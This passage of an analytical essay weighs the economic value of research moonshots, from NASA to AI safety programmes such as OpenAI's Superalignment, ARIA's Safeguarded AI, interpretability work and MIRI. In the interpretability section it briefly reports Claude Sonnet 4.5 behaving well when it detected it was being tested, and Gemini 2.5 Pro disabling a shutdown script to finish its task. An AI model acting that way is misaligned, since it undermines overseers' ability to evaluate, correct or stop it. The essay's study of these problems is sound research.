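Some also argue that missions attract money that ordinary research would not. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (2019), the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Heidi Williams suggest that moonshots may be justified because large research budgets need a vision that can keep political support. They cite a proposal to raise federal research funding by about $100 billion a year, from 0.7% to 1.2% of GDP. If a moonshot raises the total research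 budget, supporters can fairly credit it with the return on the extra research.

Apollo supports this argument only in part. NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, which surely would not have happened without the race to the Moon. But the share had fallen to 1.9% by 1970 and stayed at or below 1% from 1975 until the end of the century. The mission brought in a great deal of money for about a decade but did not create lasting support for research on that scale.

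The evidence for other parts of the case is mixed. NASA's contractors invested heavily in buildings and equipment, as Mazzucato would expect, but they did not become more productive. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that companies increase their own research spending only slightly when the government spends more on nondefense research as a whole.

The best evidence for Mazzucato in these studies is that most of the budget changes they examined had a specific long-term objective, such as reducing deaths from cancer, and that the nondefense changes earned high returns. But defense budgets also had clear objectives, and their returns are uncertain. None of the studies compares a mission with the same amount of money spent on research without one. The studies support public research in general more than they support organizing it around missions.

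Whalley argues in the American Economic Association interview that people should judge a mission-led program by how much they value completing the mission. Mazzucato could largely accept this, because the missions she proposes have goals that many people value for their own sake. This argument is a reasonable defense of a program that succeeds, but not of one that misses its goal. Evidence from Apollo's contractors suggests that side effects can be small even when the engineering goes well.

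### What NASA's economic impact reports count

NASA now publishes reports on its economic impact, which address a different question from these studies. For fiscal year 2023, NASA reported that it generated more than $75.6 billion in economic output and supported about 305,000 jobs. That output was about three times its budget of about $25.4 billion, but the ratio doesn't show that each dollar spent returned three dollars.

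The $75.6 billion is an input-output estimate that counts total sales instead of value added. If a contractor sells NASA a part for $100 and buys $60 of metal to make it, the total goes up by $160, although the two firms have produced only $100 worth of goods between them. The report also lists patents and other results of technology transfer, but the dollar total doesn't include their value to their users.

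Like UKAEA's £1.4 billion, NASA's total doesn't account for the work that the same people and factories would have done otherwise. The space race multiplier of 0.3 accounts for some of this. If it applied to the whole 2023 budget, NASA would have added about $7.6 billion to output, a tenth of the published figure. But the multiplier comes from manufacturing contracts in a different era, so it may be too low for NASA today.

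## What AI safety moonshots have left behind, 2015 to 2026

Economists still disagree about NASA after sixty years of data. The AI safety moonshots of the past decade have much shorter records, and most of what is known about them comes from people who ran them, worked on them or left them in frustration. Nobody seems to have independently evaluated any of the four programs below.

Much of the work in AI safety gradually improves current systems. In December 2025, Arb Research, which surveys the field every year, estimated that one kind of this work, correcting models by adjusting their output, had more than 500 full-time staff. The moonshots took on harder questions, such as how people could control a system far more capable than they are.

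Some funders back such projects despite the poor odds because the possible loss is so large. A program with a 1% chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster is worth $10 billion on average. But nobody can measure that chance, and if it is actually a thousand times smaller, the program is worth only $10 million. Some researchers also expect gradual improvements to fail once AI systems greatly surpass people, in which case only a full solution would help.

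| Program | Stated goal | Resources | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | Solve the core technical problems of controlling superhuman AI by 2027 | About 25 people and a promised 20% of computing power | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, Britain) | Run AI in critical systems under mathematical safety guarantees | £59 million | ARIA changed its aims from November 2025; it ends in late 2027 |
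| Full reverse-engineering of neural networks (many groups) | A complete account of how a network works | No published total | Google DeepMind's team adopted more modest aims in 2025 |
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | A mathematical theory of agents that could guide safe designs | A small team | MIRI parted with the team in June 2024 |

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Companies train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working when the answers are too difficult to judge. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was giving a new team four years to solve this problem for systems much smarter than humans. The team planned to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI conceded that the effort was "not guaranteed to succeed". It hoped that even an unconvincing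 solution would help others plan, so it was already using possible byproducts to partially defend the project.

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, once both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had never specified how it would calculate the 20%, and it did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep pace with each new model.

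If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI never gave the plan a fair test. The American fusion plan of 1980 did not get one either, so in both cases the missed goal is poor evidence about whether the idea could have worked.

The team's best-known byproduct is a paper of December 2023 on "weak-to-strong generalization". Researchers cannot yet study people supervising a superhuman AI, so Collin Burns and colleagues had a small AI model supervise a large one. The small model labeled a set of questions, making many mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. The question was whether the large model would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. Researchers score the result as follows:

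performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 75%, and the same student would have reached 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2, could nearly match GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

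OpenAI's competitor Anthropic now uses this problem to test AI research agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap in judging chatbot answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model in Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives this failure as much prominence as the success.

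The paper has therefore given researchers a convenient test, but there is little evidence so far that it has made any AI product safer. Some of the test's users also helped create it, since Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both the 2023 paper and the Anthropic study. Fortune (2024) lists Kirchner and Burns among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August of that year. Anthropic is also pursuing the team's larger plan of automating safety research, so the researchers who left probably spread more of the team's work beyond OpenAI than the paper did.

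OpenAI can claim only part of the credit for either. It already had an alignment team, whose members joined the new one, and computer scientists had studied training on unreliable labels for decades. The experiment is simple enough that somebody else would probably have tried it within a year or two. But 25 people working for ten months is only about 20 person-years, so the byproduct did not have to be worth much to cover the salaries, though the cost of the computing is unknown.

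Critics objected to the program's premise as well as its execution. Soon after the launch, Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company should stop rather than try to control what it was building. If that is right, a safety team could do harm by making further development look acceptable, and useful papers would not make up for that harm.

### Safeguarded AI

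The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder modeled on DARPA, wanted stronger assurance than tests can give. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes a "gatekeeper" that would combine scientific models with mathematical proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. According to the notice, very little research had gone into such guarantees because people considered them impossible or impractical.

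Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to balance an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would have a mathematical model of the grid and a limit on the acceptable risk of a blackout. The AI would have to prove that its method stayed within the limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The gatekeeper would block any method without a valid proof. The guarantee would still depend on how well the model matched the real grid.

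ARIA planned to spend £18 million of the program's £59 million on a single team that would develop AI for this purpose. Its *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) set a deadline of October 1, but by the end of November ARIA had canceled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills "soon by default". He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win when a colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately.

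Dalrymple was judging whether the funding would achieve anything that wouldn't happen without it, and did so before ARIA had spent the money. By contrast, Japan's Fifth Generation project had already built its special machines when ordinary workstations overtook them. ARIA kept the £18 million, however, and moved it to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

Fast progress also undermined the program's other plans. ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of giving the public general access. The agency says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It dropped a planned round of funding for uses in physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new aims in May 2026. She also judges in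 *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient instead.

The change of aim makes the program harder to judge. More secure internet software would have been a spinoff under the original plan but is an application under the new one, so ARIA could meet its current goal in 2027 without having come any closer to the 2024 goal. An evaluator assessing the original moonshot's worth should still count such software as a spinoff.

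There are few spinoffs to count yet. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. ARIA will release the proof tools as open source, and Ammann expects the most important uses to come from other people after the program ends. The basic idea is older. About a decade ago, a DARPA program under Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA, showed that software mathematically proven correct could withstand sustained attacks, including attacks on a helicopter. Arb Research lists several other organizations pursuing guarantees for AI.

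ARIA's reason for canceling the £18 million grant could also apply to the tools. If general AI models will soon write proofs well, their makers may also soon build good software for checking those proofs. Ammann replies that existing proof software was designed for people and cannot handle the volume that many AI agents working in parallel will produce. That is a good reason to build new software, but companies that sell AI programming agents have the same reason to build it.

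Outside critics have mostly questioned whether the work is feasible. Arb describes a neighboring group of researchers who think formal verification "may be too hard" and instead try to prove that a safety method would work given unlimited data and computing power. ARIA's change of course doesn't settle whether formal verification is feasible, because the agency stopped for a different reason.

### The attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks

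Training a neural network adjusts a huge number of numerical settings, and no programmer writes the rules the network ends up following. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules from the network's internal activity. The most ambitious want a complete account, like an engineer recovering source code from a finished program. They could then check whether an AI system was deceiving its users by examining how it works internally, without relying on its behavior.

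This moonshot had no single sponsor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from at least a dozen organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. No one group could end the project, but Google DeepMind's change of direction mattered because its team had been one of the most prominent.

The team spent much of 2024 on the sparse autoencoder. Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale model that redescribes the network's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, each of which should ideally stand for one idea. In a common version, training minimizes this quantity:

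reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

A larger λ produces a shorter description that is easier to read but leaves more out. Researchers competed to improve this trade-off. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's team admits that it did not know what a given amount of error meant in practice. The team had predicted that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

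According to Google DeepMind's summary, the team now picks specific safety problems and measures its progress on test tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up on a complete account by the summer of 2025. Nanda suggested in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could be enough when combined with other safety methods.

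The best example of a practical byproduct comes from Anthropic, which used knowledge of a model's internals to repair a safety test that no longer worked. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its existing tests found no misconduct, because the model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this detection and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate of misconduct then rose to about 8%.

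The method owed little to the larger ambition, however. Sparse autoencoders did no better in this case than simpler ways of finding the pattern, and researchers had done similar arithmetic on computer representations of words since 2013. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers should try simple methods first. But Lindsey's team had developed its skills partly through more ambitious work, and Google DeepMind's researchers consider such skills a major benefit of the field.

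Another of their examples supports that claim less strongly, because people with no background in reverse-engineering could have done the same work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, saw that its instructions conflicted, and rewrote them to give shutdown priority. The model then complied every time.

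The announcement drew criticism from opposite sides. Richard Ngo, who studies the theory of intelligent agents, said the field seemed to have "given up" on the kind of science that could solve the problem, but also thought the new approach more principled than much other safety work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the retreat had come too late. Hendrycks had left the approach off a 2021 list of research priorities and called its disappointing results "entirely foreseeable". If Hendrycks was right, the main loss was the other research that talented people could have done during those years, as with the scientists SDI employed.

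Others have not retreated. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares a 2022 study with recent work. The earlier researchers used more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen components of 64 channels each) to explain one simple behavior. Gao's group has explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it trained to be easier to understand. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One reader replied that the goal was unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The progress so far is a long way from a complete account of any model in public use.

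### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has changed its purpose more often than any other organization here. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe.

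From 2013, MIRI mainly researched agent foundations, the mathematics of systems that pursue goals. Standard decision theory treats a decision-maker as separate from the world, like a chess player looking down at the board. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about and might be able to alter its own program. The researchers wanted to understand such agents well enough to say what a safe design would require.

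In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to more practical engineering, which it largely kept confidential. MIRI (2020) quotes its director, Nate Soares, as writing that this engineering had "largely failed". His judgment did not cover MIRI's research on agent foundations, which continued. Because MIRI published so little of the engineering, outsiders cannot use its results or learn much from its mistakes. Secrecy delayed the benefits of SDI's adaptive optics and may have prevented MIRI's engineering from producing any.

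MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) left open whether its ideas would return in another form. By early 2024, MIRI thought safety research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and its priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward superhuman AI. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with the agent foundations team. A staff member, who still thought the team's research did more good than harm, explained that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to support it. Money was probably not the main reason, since a summary of MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) puts its reserves at two years' spending.

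Two of the byproducts are ways of describing decisions. One is Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which represent a choice as a table. If someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the rows are the person's options, the columns are the possible weather and the cells are the outcomes. Game theorists had used such tables for decades, but Garrabrant worked out how to compare and combine the many ways of dividing the same world into an agent and its surroundings.

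Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with decisions in which the agent cannot assign exact probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 7 points in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 points on a dry day and nothing if it rains. Leaving it is worth 9 points on average at a 10% chance of rain, but only 4 at 60%. An agent that prepares for the worst case compares 4 with 7 and takes the umbrella. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published this kind of rule in 1989, and Kosoy and Appel extended it to agents that learn over time.

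Evidence that anyone uses these ideas comes mostly from people close to the work. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee said many of the team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency". A skeptical participant wanted concrete reasons to give to MIRI rather than to other groups. Arb Research still lists agent foundations and Kosoy's research as separate, active lines of work, so the ideas have survived among theorists. Ammann's plan for ARIA calls for mathematics that can handle uncertain probabilities, which is the subject of infra-Bayesianism, but its selected reading list omits Kosoy and Appel's work.

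MIRI may have mattered more for helping to build the field of AI safety than for its mathematics. It spent much of 2006 to 2012 creating communities of people concerned about the risks of AI, and later helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research, another safety group. Nobody has estimated how much more slowly the field would have grown without MIRI.

Some people inside and outside MIRI opposed its latest change of direction. Staff member Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term. A reader of the June newsletter pointed out that a pause in AI development would be valuable only if researchers used the time, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting people who could do so.

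The engineers who left Japan's ICOT had jobs waiting at their old companies, but MIRI's mathematicians did not. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, published in August 2024, Abram Demski reported being out of work for a little over a month without yet receiving a grant, and asked readers for donations to continue the research. Several former members applied for money through a new network called AFFINE, but it received only relatively small amounts.

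## Using the record to value AI safety moonshots

A funder considering another program like OpenAI's Superalignment or ARIA's Safeguarded AI has to estimate the value of its byproducts before anyone knows what they will be. The record of older programs offers some guidance on how far to trust such an estimate, but AI safety differs from those programs in several ways that affect how well the guidance applies.

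### Hits and missions

Some funders of AI safety research already expect most of their grants to fail. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, published an essay by Holden Karnofsky on "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the rare successes were big enough to make up for the failures. By this reasoning, a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one that is certain to prevent 500.

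An early response, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, took the policy to mean that 90% of grants would have no impact. Byproducts play no part in the argument on that reading, and Karnofsky's examples of hits are consistent with it. The Rockefeller Foundation funded farming research so that poor countries could grow more food, and Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill because she wanted women to have one. Both donors got roughly what they had paid for, so these hits were applications rather than spinoffs.

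Even so, a funder who uses expected value has a good reason to count byproducts. An expected value covers every outcome, and a program with a 2% chance of success has a 98% chance of ending with byproducts alone. If the funder values failure at zero, a failed program that trained fifty researchers counts the same as one that left nothing. Some byproducts are also major successes themselves, such as chirped pulse amplification, which no funder could have ordered in 1980 because nobody had thought of using it in a laser.

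The opposing view is that a program should be judged by its mission. GAO noted in 1977 that Chase's study of NASA had not tried to assess how well the agency did its main work, such as exploring space. In a passage that Pike quotes, it added that Chase's results were "not crucial" to setting NASA's budget, because defense contracts, energy research or a tax cut could have had similar effects.

In AI safety, too, a funder that wants better tools for reading a network's internal activity can pay someone to build them. A moonshot's byproducts are therefore worth no more to that funder than the cost of the cheapest other way to get them. Some byproducts have no other supplier, so they still belong in the valuation, but it has to count only what the moonshot adds beyond the alternatives, which can reverse the decision about whether to fund it.

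### A program that costs $60 million

All but one of the numbers in this example are invented. A program costs $60 million and has a 2% chance of a success worth $2 billion. Its backers expect it to produce byproducts worth $50 million if it fails.

net value = (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of byproducts) − cost

With the byproducts at full value, the total is $40 million + $49 million − $60 million = $29 million. Without them it is −$20 million, so whether the total is positive depends on the byproducts.

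Now suppose that only 24% of the byproducts are additional, and that half of those arrive in time to be useful. The byproducts are then worth $6 million instead of $50 million, and the program's net value falls to about −$14 million. The other numbers in this example are invented, but the 24% is roughly the share, by value, of the products in Chapman's study that would not have existed without NASA's technology.

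The value given to byproducts also affects how likely the mission must be to succeed for the program to be worth funding. A 0.5% chance is enough if byproducts are counted at full value, but the chance must be at least 2.7% after the reduction. Nobody can estimate the odds of solving a basic research problem precisely enough to tell those two figures apart, so a generous estimate of byproducts can easily make a program look worth funding when its mission is not worth the money.

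If success were worth $20 billion, the mission alone would be worth $400 million and the byproducts would hardly matter. They matter most when the mission comes close to paying for itself. A positive result is not enough to justify the grant, because the +$29 million is a return of about $1.48 for each dollar and ordinary safety research might do better.

### Why 24% is not a constant

Chapman's share came from what companies told the researchers about technologies NASA had chosen to publish as successes. The companies may have exaggerated NASA's role or played it down, and nobody checked their answers against what competitors were doing at the time.

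The share is also cruder than a real estimate of additionality, for the same reasons that made Pike's ten-cent figure unreliable.

The share depends heavily on which products are in the sample. Leaving out about $10 billion of commercial aircraft sales, which were not really spinoffs, raises the share from 24% to about 43%. The table shows how this affects the invented program.

| Byproducts that count | Expected value of byproducts | Net value of program |
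|---|---|---|
| All of them | $49 million | +$29 million |
| 43%, all in time | $21 million | +$1 million |
| 24%, half in time | $6 million | −$14 million |
| None | $0 | −$20 million |

The program breaks even when about 41% of the claimed value is both additional and timely. A funder can ask the program's backers for evidence that their own byproducts would meet that threshold, without accepting any particular estimate of the share from NASA's history.

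### What a safety byproduct has to do

Memory foam can be valued by what people will pay for it, but a safety technique's value is the risk it removes, and a technique can be popular without removing much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF is commercially valuable because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Its wide use is therefore weak evidence that the world would have lacked it without safety researchers.

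Test scores can mislead in a similar way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety tests. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences. The ability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so this supposed measure of alignment tracked general ability at least as well as most tests of ability did.

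A byproduct that raises such a score may only produce a gain that the next, more capable model would have produced anyway. The models in the study are now old, and a correlation between rankings does not prove that any one technique is useless. But checking for the correlation takes little effort, and a funder could ask for it before crediting a program with progress on a benchmark.

Most safety byproducts have no price. Their value depends on how much they lower the risk of a disaster, which is as hard to measure as a moonshot's chance of success. The $50 million in the example would have to be someone's judgment, most likely the grant applicants'.

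Byproducts also lose more of their value by arriving late in AI safety. NASTRAN, NASA's program for calculating stress in structures, would still have saved engineers money if it had come out ten years later. A method for catching a deceptive AI system is of little use once the system has done its damage. Byproducts also take time to reach users, about five years for NASA's contractors. If a safety program's byproducts appear evenly over six years, and the systems they are meant for arrive after three, half of them come too late. The half in the example could come from a calculation like this, but nobody knows when those systems will arrive.

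### Byproducts that do harm

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. RLHF helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use, and those products attracted investment. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that this effect was small, partly because other people were increasingly likely to develop the method anyway. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* calls that a dangerous argument and contends that the harm is much greater than it looks.

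Whoever is right about the size, supporters who discount a program's harms because they would have happened anyway must apply the same discount to benefits from the same technique. If companies would have developed RLHF a few months later, the researchers who did it first deserve little blame for the faster progress and little credit for the better-behaved models.

One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay tried to quantify the harm. The participant accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5%, and guessed that such an increase could bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks. A safety program with a tenth of ChatGPT's effect would then shorten the time to prepare by about a day. If a day is worth $1 million, another invented number, that reduces the net value of the useful byproducts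 in the example from $6 million to $5 million. A program with ChatGPT's full effect would do $7 million to $14 million of harm, more than its byproducts are worth.

Techniques that make AI obey its developers can also serve bad developers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of this but argues against stopping the research, since badly aligned systems are dangerous too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests looking for methods that lower the risk of an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what a model does. It also recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of possible misuse. A funder could use those assessments to subtract the expected harm from misuse when valuing a project's byproducts.

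### A small field

AI safety's small size is a point in favor of moonshots. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites estimates ranging from under 1% to 2% for safety's share of AI publications. NASA's patent on a cochlear implant made little difference because teams in several countries were already working on the device. In a field with few researchers, a program is less likely to have rivals about to publish the same thing, so a larger share of its byproducts may be things that would not have existed without it.

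This holds best for subjects that companies have no reason to study. MIRI's theory of agents probably had fewer potential inventors than RLHF did. But a small field also has few experienced people to hire. If a moonshot recruits twenty of them from other safety projects, the funder should subtract what they would have produced there, which could cancel much of the gain.

### Proofs that took years and then took days

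By the bring-forward formula, having the $100 million invention ten years sooner is worth about $772 million, but having it one month sooner is worth only about $8 million. If AI can soon do a piece of research that would have taken people another decade, doing that research now loses about 99% of its value.

Something close to this happened in mathematics in 2026. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This is very slow for people, because they have to write out even the steps a mathematician would consider too obvious to mention.

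| Proof | Who formalized it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups | 15 people | Six years |
| The same theorem and three others from the classification | An AI-assisted team based mainly at Tsinghua University | January to August 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of AI agents with occasional advice from one researcher | 11 days, published September 2026 |
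| The whole classification | Dozens of AI agents directed by the staff of Axiom Math | 24 days, published October 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again | 1,000 AI agents | 28.7 hours, published November 2026 |

*AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026), published in *China Science Daily* on September 3, reported that a member of the Tsinghua team thought a complete formal proof of the classification was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced one. Mathematicians had also expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, and had begun a community effort in 2024. A donor who funded that effort to get the formal proof sooner would have overestimated the wait for it by years, though the effort may have been worth funding for other reasons.

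Specialized tools lost their advantage even faster. Anthropic's agents first failed because they lost track of the project, then succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed for this kind of work. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that about two months later, agents running a newer model succeeded with ordinary programming tools and a shared database. They produced a third as much output and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The repeat was easier because Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first attempt. Still, Japan's inference machines lost their advantage to ordinary workstations in much the same way.

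ARIA's tools for writing and checking proofs face the same risk. But a safety guarantee also needs a correct definition of safety and a good model of the system. Anthropic could confirm that its agents had proved the right theorem by comparing their statement with the one in Lean's main library, but no library contains the correct definition of a safe electricity grid. As proofs become easier to produce, good models become more useful, so AI progress could raise the value of ARIA's modeling work.

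### Safety research at $4 an hour

AI agents can also do some safety research directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents a small model with a measurable fault, such as deception or agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Each team had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the fault. For every test, the researchers calculated:

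gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 20%, and a method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero, however well it did on the others. This made it harder to do well by concentrating on a single easy test.

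For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the hardware that trained the models. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours, at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

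The comparison gave the agents an advantage. They could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their performance. In a separate trial, a Claude model trained an early version of a slightly stronger one, which then scored 65% on a safety audit. The released version of the stronger model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

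Backers who promise that a moonshot will yield better training methods for faults like these are therefore offering something that agents may soon produce for a few hundred dollars. They could reply that moonshots helped create the agents, since automating safety research was the Superalignment team's plan and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both its best-known paper and this study. That is a fair claim to some credit for a past program, but a new moonshot will have to compete with what the agents can already do.

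A short lead can still be valuable if it comes at the right time. Suppose that during one critical month AI systems have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, and a new technique would cut that risk by a tenth. Having the technique for that month is worth $10 million, more than all the useful byproducts in the $60 million example. However, a funder cannot know which month will be the critical one.

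Some kinds of safety research may also take longer to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. Deciding from a collection of test results whether a new model is safe to release is a fuzzy task, and people often get it wrong without noticing.

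For example, suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but that could rise to 10% if they share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, expect AI agents to make this problem worse, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and training teaches them to produce work that human reviewers will approve. Chen and colleagues also concede that their method needs a benchmark to aim at, and that some serious faults may appear only after days of work, which would leave agents with far fewer attempts.

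Byproducts that help with fuzzy tasks could therefore keep most of their bring-forward value while proofs and training methods lose theirs. But byproducts for fuzzy tasks are also the hardest to value in advance. MIRI's work on decisions under uncertainty may be one such byproduct.
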